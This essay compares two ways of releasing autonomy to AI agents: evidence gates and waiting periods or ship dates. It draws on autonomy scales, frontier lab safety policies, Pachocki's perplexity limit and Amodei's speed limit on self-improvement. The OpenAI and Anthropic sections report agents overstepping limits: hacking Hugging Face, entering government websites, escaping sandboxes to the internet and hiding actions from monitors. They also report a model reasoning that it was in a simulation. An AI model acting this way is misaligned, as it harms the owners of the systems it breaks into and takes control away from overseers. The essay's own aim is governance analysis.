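# Releasing AI autonomy on performance evidence or on a calendar

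## What is being scheduled, and the ways to schedule it

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as editing files, browsing the web, running code or sending messages. A cautious developer or employer starts by having a person approve each step, and later has to decide when the agent may do more alone. That decision can depend on how well the agent has performed, on a date or waiting period, or on both. Disputes over these schedules easily become confused because "autonomy", "time-based" and "capability-based" each have more than one common meaning.

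### Autonomy as a permission

*Autonomy* is how much a system is permitted to do without a person approving or watching each step. *Capability* is what the system can do when it tries, whether or not it is permitted to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision made by its developers. With the same model, tools and environment, an agent can stop for its user before every action or run to the end alone. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day unwatched with only a calculator has more autonomy but less agency than one that has many powerful tools and checks with its user at every turn.

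Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role left to the user. They describe how one agent would handle the same request at each of five levels. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level and user's role | How the work proceeds | Control left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans; the agent offers searches, summaries or code on demand | The whole workflow; the agent executes nothing without a request or an approval |
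| 2, collaborator | User and agent edit one plan and divide the tasks | The user can change the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3, consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for expertise and preferences | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4, approver | The agent acts alone until it meets a failure, a login screen or a consequential step | The user supplies credentials and approves or rejects |
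| 5, observer | The agent plans, acts and works around obstacles alone | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

A higher level of autonomy does not make an agent better. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, and see a place for it mainly in closed test environments or where human intervention would make the result worse. They also warn that a level 4 user who has stopped paying attention may approve whatever appears. This matters for any schedule because the agent would then have less oversight than its level implies.

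Graded scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely, and adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels for its own risk tiers. Some scales, however, measure capability rather than permission. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe autonomy as an agent's ability to operate without human intervention or guidance, and one of the scales they survey grades agents by how many tasks they can perform unaided. The test that Feng and colleagues propose also measures capability, because it measures how much autonomy an agent could use successfully. It starts the agent with no help, adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes, and assigns a level based on the help it needed.

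In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) use separate scales for what an AI agent can do and how much autonomy it is allowed. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and wrote their framework for reviewing the company's own AI projects. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability from C1 to C5, and that rating caps the autonomy they may allow, from A1 to A5. How much autonomy they allow within that cap depends on the impact of the agent's mistakes, whether anyone can reverse them, and who will answer for them. The paper compares agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a task and still need a signature before doing it.

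Usage data give some idea of the gap between what models can do and what people allow them to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and the growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic would have expected a jump with each new model if capability alone determined run length, so it concludes that people were granting less latitude than the models could handle. The inference is reasonable but loose, because the user base was growing fast, the product was changing, and the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

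Anthropic presents its figures alongside a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.5. Because a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task rather than how long the model runs, subtracting 45 minutes from five hours doesn't give the amount of unused autonomy.

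A system can be capable of a task and still unfit to do it alone. *Readiness* for a given grant of autonomy means that the system, its safeguards and the people overseeing it together keep the risk below a stated level. Because readiness depends on all three, a team can lose it without any change in the model, for instance when its only experienced reviewer leaves.

### The decisions that release autonomy

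Public release is the most visible of these decisions. It gives customers access to a model, and they set many of its permissions. *Internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that made it, often happens earlier and sometimes without any public release. A company or a customer can also widen an agent's permissions, by giving it new tools or removing an approval step, and can let it run longer unattended. Moving an agent to a level with more autonomy is a *promotion*, and moving it to a level with less is a *demotion*.

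The remaining decision is whether a model may work on AI research, including building its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It uses the term *recursive self-improvement* only for the endpoint, a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The term also has a broader sense, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The broader sense is more useful for scheduling because a company releases autonomy in research gradually, long before people are no longer involved.

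Companies can set a separate timetable for each of these steps. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, published on 30 November 2026, reports that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one model and paused the general release of new ones, while a new 14-day wait applied only to using a model to improve future models. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would require companies to assess risk each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as at launch. A schedule that covers only the launch does not cover the model's earlier use inside the company.

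People also give agents much of their autonomy without any stated rule. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped watching. These users were deciding for themselves, but *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that in a workplace, the person working with an agent is not always the one who chose its autonomy level, gains from its use or answers for the consequences.

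### Evidence gates, ship dates and waiting periods

An *evidence gate* is a rule that a system may be granted autonomy only after it has achieved specified results. A *ship date* is a deadline for a company to release a model or grant autonomy. A *waiting period* is the minimum time before anyone may grant autonomy.

People describe both ship dates and waiting periods as time-based, but a ship date sets the latest day on which the agent can receive its new autonomy, while a waiting period sets the earliest. The phrase "after 30 days" can express either rule, so two people can agree to it while one understands that the agent will have the autonomy by day 30 and the other understands only that it won't have it sooner.

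In the same notation, an evidence gate requires that T ≥ E, where E is the day on which the system first shows the required results. Nobody knows E in advance, and it may never arrive. Both the gate and the waiting period can hold back a release, but of the three rules only the ship date can force one. When D falls before E, the company has to miss the date, release without the evidence, or settle for weaker evidence. *Schedule pressure* means commercial or organisational incentives to grant autonomy sooner than the evidence supports, and a ship date is one common form of it.

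The rules also use different units. Waiting periods and ship dates are set in days, while an evidence gate is usually set in *exposure*, the amount of relevant use a system has had, measured in tasks, runs or miles. The successes and failures over that exposure make up a *track record*, which applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Feng and colleagues build this condition into their proposal for autonomy certificates. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate would lapse when the agent or its setting changes, rather than after a fixed term. A new tool or operating environment can invalidate it, and the developer must then apply again, though minor updates could go through a faster review.

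### Two meanings of "capability-based"

Managers usually use "capability-based release" to mean that an agent has become good enough to be trusted with a task. An agent that fixes more faults and introduces fewer is given wider permissions. In the safety policies of AI laboratories, the phrase tends to mean that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous without stronger safeguards. A *capability threshold* is a level of capability at which a developer has said that it must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Better results therefore loosen the limits on a system under the first meaning but tighten them under the second.

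A single result can therefore be a reason both to loosen and to tighten the limits on an agent. If an agent becomes much better at finding security holes in software, its employer has a reason to let it check code with less supervision, but its developer has a reason to restrict it, since the same skill would help an intruder. A rule about trust also needs a test of how reliably the agent does its assigned work, while a rule about danger needs a test of the most the agent could do, including things it never does in ordinary use.

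Amodei proposes a rule of the tightening kind. According to Diario TI, he would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, and he would let a qualified agency set the thresholds. Feng and colleagues criticise setting such thresholds by asking whether an agent can complete a risky task entirely by itself. In their example, an agent that fails to earn money alone but succeeds once a user clicks to approve a step would be judged safer than one that needs no approval, although the risk is nearly the same. Withholding autonomy does little to contain a dangerous capability when approval is that easy.

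### A coding agent that may merge alone

One example can illustrate all of these distinctions. A company uses a coding agent to write changes to its software. The agent submits each change as a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect, and a human reviewer approves the merge, which adds the change to the shared code. The agent makes 40 merges a day, every day of the week, and merged code reaches customers the same day. A manager wants the agent to start merging without the reviewer's approval in 30 days, by which time it will have made 1,200 merges.

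Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced the history of 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools. With three of the tools (Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot), agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, but fewer than 0.1% ended in a merge that an agent had authorised. Human authority over merges did not guarantee human review, since 76.5% of the pull requests involving OpenAI's tools were merged or closed with no recorded review. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same user had submitted and merged 77.51% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.63% of merged human ones, and suggests that projects require approval from a third party.

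Nearly all of Chung and Hassan's data come from mid-2025, and the tools have changed since then. On 1 September 2026, GitHub, the largest host of such projects, announced that its automated reviewer can now approve pull requests. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of merges at a financial technology company, cites the announcement.

The size of the step the manager wants depends on the scale. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the reviewer is now an approver if the agent does the rest of its work alone. Without the approval, she becomes something close to an observer, although she could still undo a bad merge, which is more control than level 5 leaves. Zheng and colleagues would let an agent act without prior approval at their middle level, A3, if its actions are reversible. Their example is a coding agent committing changes to a repository, but this example fits less well where customers receive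 the code within hours.

Under an evidence gate, the company first writes down the results it needs. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes replacing the human approval of each merge with automatic checks on test coverage, security scans and style. A gate for the agent as a whole might require no more than 2 serious faults in 500 consecutive reviewed merges. At 40 merges a day, the agent could pass on day 13 at the earliest, but it could still be failing on day 90.

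If the manager's 30 days are a ship date, the agent starts merging without the reviewer's approval by day 30, no matter how many merges she has rejected. If they are a waiting period, the agent may not merge alone before day 30, however clean its record, and from then on the company may allow it to but doesn't have to.

Suppose the supplier replaces the underlying model at the end of day 20. The count toward 500 merges restarts because the record belonged to the old version, so the gate cannot open before day 33. The ship date does not change. The waiting period restarts only if the company tied it to the version rather than the project, a detail that is easy to leave out of the rule. If the new model can break into the company's own systems, a capability threshold may require stronger safeguards before it merges anything alone, even if all its merges so far have been faultless.

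## The case for releasing autonomy on performance evidence

Supporters of evidence gates argue that a company should base its decision on evidence about the harm it wants to avoid. If it worries that a coding agent will send faulty software to customers, it should look at the agent's record of faults, because the time since the agent arrived is at best a rough substitute for that record. Supporters also expect a gate to keep working when progress is faster or slower than planned, and to hold back an unfit system for as long as it stays unfit. Developers who want more autonomy for their systems then have a reason to make them safer.

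### Why results rather than dates

Suppose the coding agent passes its gate with 2 serious faults in 500 reviewed merges. Its observed fault rate is 0.4%, or about 5 serious faults a month at 1,200 merges a month. If the merges are alike and independent, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.3%, or 15 faults a month. The company can compare these figures with the number of faults its customers will tolerate. It could not calculate either figure if it knew only that the agent had been working for 30 days.

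The company has to choose the required result before it sees the agent's actual result, or it can change the requirement to match what the agent achieved. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post on the first version of OpenAI's safety policy, approves of making development and deployment depend on risk assessments "in a prespecified way". The writer then withdrew most of the praise and hoped that OpenAI would lower its thresholds. A threshold set in advance can still give little protection if it is set at the wrong level.

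Dates also depend on a forecast. A laboratory that agrees to hold back its next models for a year is guessing how capable they will be when the year ends. If they improve twice as fast as it expected, it will release twice the improvement it planned for. A limit set at a level of capability applies whenever the models reach that level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of an avalanche of basic advances in training methods "as soon as 2027", as The Free Press Journal reports, and a calendar drawn up today would not account for them. An evidence gate can also open early. If the coding agent passed on day 13, a reviewer bound by a 30-day waiting period would spend 17 more days approving merges that the agent had already qualified to make alone.

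A gate based on performance evidence may block a system's release indefinitely, which matters if some systems never become fit for release. An Axios article carried in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe it is no longer safe to release their companies' most powerful internal models. If they are right, a waiting period would only delay the release of those models.

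A gate holds back an unfit system only if the company limits the number of attempts, because a system that is tested repeatedly until it passes will eventually pass by chance. For example, an agent whose true rate of serious faults is 1%, two and a half times the rate the gate allows, has about a 12% chance of completing any one run of 500 merges with no more than 2 faults. Over five separate runs, which take about two months at 40 merges a day, its chance of passing at least once is nearly one half.

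One argument for gates is that they give people who want autonomy sooner a reason to reduce the system's faults or build something that catches them, whereas under a ship date they need only wait. OpenAI applied a rule of this kind to its own researchers in August 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a new model called Astra showed signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI held back many research workloads until they met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes to get there". Anyone who wanted their work running again therefore had a reason to help with the security work, but also a reason to argue for a lower standard. The case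 for gates also assumes that tests reveal how a system will behave in use.

### From evaluation to decision

The large AI laboratories have written evidence gates into company policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared early versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the three shared a sequence:

1. The company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, typically during training, before deployment and again afterwards. The tests try to draw out the most the model can do.
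2. It compares the results with its capability thresholds.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, the company applies the safeguards that the policy attaches to it.
4. If those safeguards are not enough to manage the risk, the company halts deployment or further development.

The timing of the tests need not depend on the calendar either. OpenAI's original policy called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective training compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. OpenAI would first fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous skills, then test it with and without its safeguards.

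The companies differ more in who makes the decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* describes that year's arrangements. Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. When a Google DeepMind model reached an "alert threshold", the company drew up a response plan for internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to review and approve. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a safety committee of the board. In each case, people within the company's own governance judged whether the evidence was good enough.

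OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 followed the sequence closely. In August the company announced that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, and it paused some of the work. It then ran more evaluations and concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that designation. It did not rule out release, but it required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards in place first. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

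Those protections depend on the model's stage of development or deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes containing models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) during research, testing their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring them closely during internal deployment, and guarding against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and the newer document as an application of its relevant parts. The newer document covers less of the company's internal activity. OpenAI defines its risk process as covering models deployed externally, and internal deployment only in some cases, where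 a model might get around oversight.

The thresholds are under revision. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. Much of the framework dates from 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's tests and safeguards, still used the old thresholds on 17 November. The card has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability, Critical cybersecurity capability and High capability in AI self-improvement, followed by the safeguards.

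Under such a policy, a model that stays below every threshold goes ahead by default. That is reasonable if the tests are good at finding danger, but a failure to find danger is weaker evidence than a demonstration of safety. Requiring a *safety case* reverses the default. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use such arguments to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. A safety case for the coding agent might combine its fault rate with proof that automatic checks catch most of the remaining faults and that engineers can undo a bad merge within an hour. If any part of the argument failed, the agent would keep its reviewer.

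One of the 2025 policies already required something similar, an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI's leaders now want the whole industry to work this way. Pachocki has called for frontier developers to agree on standards for testing new models and for red-teaming their safety cases, or having people attack the argument, before anyone uses the model. On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that laboratories prove their safeguards before they cross each threshold.

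### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

OpenAI made two decisions in September 2026 that put this reasoning into practice. On 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Associated Press (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. The two are closely related, because an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but also more likely to get around one that someone put there on purpose. Under a fixed release date, OpenAI would have counted the persistence as progress and released the model on time.

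The decision is weaker as an example of a prespecified gate. Jain called the bar extremely high but gave no measure for it, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, while their companies were under pressure over how people might abuse their models. That timing gave OpenAI other reasons to look careful, although they don't make the safety evidence wrong. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days after the delay.

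In the other decision, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company had disclosed other cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI gave no date for resuming training and said it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

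OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the set-up of OpenAI's own services, broke out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

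A fixed pause might have lasted just as long and achieved much less, because it would not have required OpenAI to look for the holes. The length of this pause depended on repairs, as supporters of evidence gates would want. But the pause was to end when OpenAI itself was confident, and OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not question the evidence beforehand.

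The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in an outside pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

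### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

Both September decisions relied on a standard that OpenAI had not made public. On 22 November, Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed one that every laboratory could share for deciding where to stop scaling. In September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

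The measure comes from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text and code one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one. For each position in a text the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token | all earlier tokens).

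Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69. Lower scores mean better predictions. Developers compute the score on held-out data, which the model did not see in training. OpenAI used data from its internal code.

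Pachocki matched the scores of OpenAI's models with the abilities that appeared at each level. The table's third column shows each score as the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
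| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model he did not name | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | The next window | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and it began getting one answer after another when it upgraded to the model scoring about 0.76. Pachocki stressed that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

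That uncertainty is the best reason for using such an abstract measure, because a limit on perplexity also covers abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which a test for a specific ability such as hacking would miss. As PYMNTS observes, developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, but they can measure its log-perplexity during training and stop the run before it crosses a limit.

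Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed, concrete milestone. They would then set a higher level of capability with its own milestone, and eventually a framework for successive limits. Pachocki's example of a milestone, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before answering for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current auditing methods to get worse as models become more aware of when someone is testing them.

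Under the rule, laboratories would stop based on capability and continue based on evidence about oversight, with no fixed date for either. If training advances arrive quickly in 2027 and monitoring does not keep up, which Pachocki thinks likely, laboratories would reach the limit sooner and wait there longer.

### Objections to the perplexity limit

Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses. Laboratories use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. They also split text into tokens differently, which changes the score even when the predictions are equally good. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 20 on the same file, but one splits it into 25 tokens and the other into 20. Their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, a gap as large as that between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent models.

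In the passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki replied that laboratories could find transferable ways to compare their models if they made transparency a goal. Microsoft provided some support for this by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokeniser. It reported a result of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this access a special case and suggested that laboratories might in future report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the file rather than by the number of tokens. Both models in the example above would then score the same.

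Even if developers agreed on a common unit, they would still have to choose which text to test on. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures perplexity on many kinds of language rather than assuming that results on one kind carry over to others. OpenAI's figures come from its own code, which outsiders cannot inspect, and Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI also admits that the held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement.

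Reasoning is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the score as a gate. Working through a problem in writing before answering makes a model much more capable but does not lower its log-perplexity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of OpenAI's latest models, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but finds little difference in pretraining on OpenAI's own graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

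Pachocki acknowledges the gap. He answers that new and surprising capabilities emerge mainly through better prediction, and that later training draws out what the base model has made possible. GPT-4 fits this account, since it was the first of OpenAI's models to use written reasoning productively. His account is a reason for laboratories to watch perplexity, but perplexity isn't sufficient on its own. The "other measurements" in his proposal have to cover everything that laboratories add after pretraining.

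Mowshowitz also questions how much of the jump in mathematics the lower score caused, because everything about the models was improving at the same time. Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Pachocki grants that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, but defends it as a warning that new abilities are coming. If the warning doesn't identify those abilities, it is hard to say which safeguards they will need.

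Log-perplexity also has an unknown floor above zero, because some of the text is unpredictable even in principle. Small gains near that floor could mean large gains in intelligence. A fall from 0.76 to 0.7 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only 13% if it were 0.3. Laboratories setting successive limits would therefore not know how much improvement each one allowed.

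Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date for setting one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, adds that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes a passage of the essay in which Pachocki asks for an industry standard that would set both the limit and the conditions for passing it. A company can easily support a limit that has no number, though it is fair to reply that a limit chosen by OpenAI alone would not be a common one, and that OpenAI could hardly have opened the discussion without publishing its figures first.

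Altman and Brockman returned to the idea in their memo of 30 November, proposing limits that laboratories could relax as they grew more confident in safety techniques. They argued that more careful companies would fall behind without shared standards, and said that OpenAI's own September pause had seriously weakened its competitive position. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that they proposed no way to enforce the limits, whereas Amodei had asked for a law the same day.

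## The case for waiting periods and fixed dates

Unlike Pachocki's limit, a waiting period doesn't require people to agree on a score and a milestone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would keep each new frontier model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days, and he announced a 14-day version for Anthropic alone. Supporters of waiting periods argue that people can use the time to look for faults and prepare for the model, though they don't claim that time alone makes it safer. They also argue that anyone can tell when the period is over.

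### What a fixed wait offers

A rule that counts days is easy to write and fairly easy to check. Shortly before Amodei's essay, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, described how a law could apply such a rule to internal deployment:

1. During training, the developer saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model as it stands, and sends an auditor its hash. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, the numbers that training has set.
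2. For the next X days, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing, although it may carry on training it. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90.
3. After X days, the company may use the checkpoint in its ordinary work.

The auditor can start the waiting period without access to the model, because the developer only has to file a hash of its weights. A developer cannot file the hash of a model that doesn't exist yet, and changing a single weight changes the hash, so the auditor can tell if the developer filed one version and used another. The hash does not prove that nobody used the model during the wait, so the auditor would have to check that by inspecting records of what the developer ran on its computers.

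A waiting period can also work while experts disagree about how to measure danger, because they can still agree on whether 60 days have passed. Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but expects contested judgement calls about which models are dangerous, given the current state of risk assessment.

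The rule does need some measure of capability to decide which models must wait. Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could make ten small improvements and claim that none was significant. To prevent this, annawang would compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. A rough measure is good enough because it would be used only to decide which models wait, not to certify them as safe. A mistake would make a model wait unnecessarily or let it skip its wait.

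A waiting period may also reveal faults that nobody has thought to test for. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found what it called "motivated reasoning" in its Mythos 5 model. The model treated its environment as a simulation, even after it saw evidence that it was connected to the live internet. An evaluator who hadn't imagined that behaviour would have had no reason to test for it, but might notice it after working with the model for a while. Some faults emerge only over long tasks, in models that keep memories, or when many agents work together, which annawang gives as a reason to lengthen the wait as models improve. The chance of seeing a fault within 14, 60 or 90 days depends on how much relevant use the model gets in that time.

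The wait also gives people time to prepare. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". With the coding agent, the reviewer could spend the 30 days learning what kinds of mistake a new model makes, while engineers built a faster way to undo a bad merge. The company would be better prepared at the end only if it assigned people to that work.

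### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried to gain this kind of time in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in a similar style. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article critical of Amodei, points out that he led the research team that built GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam, so it released the smallest of four versions first and the other three over almost nine months. The table gives each version's size in parameters, another name for weights, using OpenAI's corrected figures.

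| Release in 2019 | Size | What OpenAI did or reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Withheld the larger versions and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the larger versions with selected research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
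| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Reported a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, and no strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI set no minimum interval between releases, but said it was staging them to give people time to assess the models and discuss their effects on society. Some of what it learned between releases influenced its decision on the largest version. Readers rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. Because the largest version scored only 0.19 points higher than the one before it, OpenAI had less to gain by holding it back.

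The delay also became less useful as others caught up. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. The lack of visible misuse is hard to interpret. The staged release may have helped people prepare, the model may never have been as dangerous as OpenAI feared, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

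### Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies should now slow down enough to develop it safely. One of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (relevant passages quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He describes a spectrum of ways to use AI in AI research, from mundane jobs that companies have given models for years, such as writing code that filters data, to full recursive self-improvement with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of full recursive self-improvement and that no company should do it.

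Amodei proposes a waiting period to draw a line between these extremes. The law would bar a significantly more capable frontier model from helping to improve later ones. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic's own rule, which Amodei calls an experiment, applies for the first 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety, security and alignment work is exempt. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic will use the model for safety and security research during the wait only after confirming that internal use is safe.

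Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The loop is recursive self-improvement, which can speed up because each model may shorten the work on the next. There is some evidence that AI is already having this effect. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed much of the gain to AI assistance (WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

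A simple example shows how a wait limits the loop. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build the first successor to its current model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The first six successors take 120, 60, 30, 15, 7.5 and 3.75 days. Without a wait, even an endless series of successors would take no more than 240 days. Now suppose the company must wait before it uses each model, and no research happens in the meantime.

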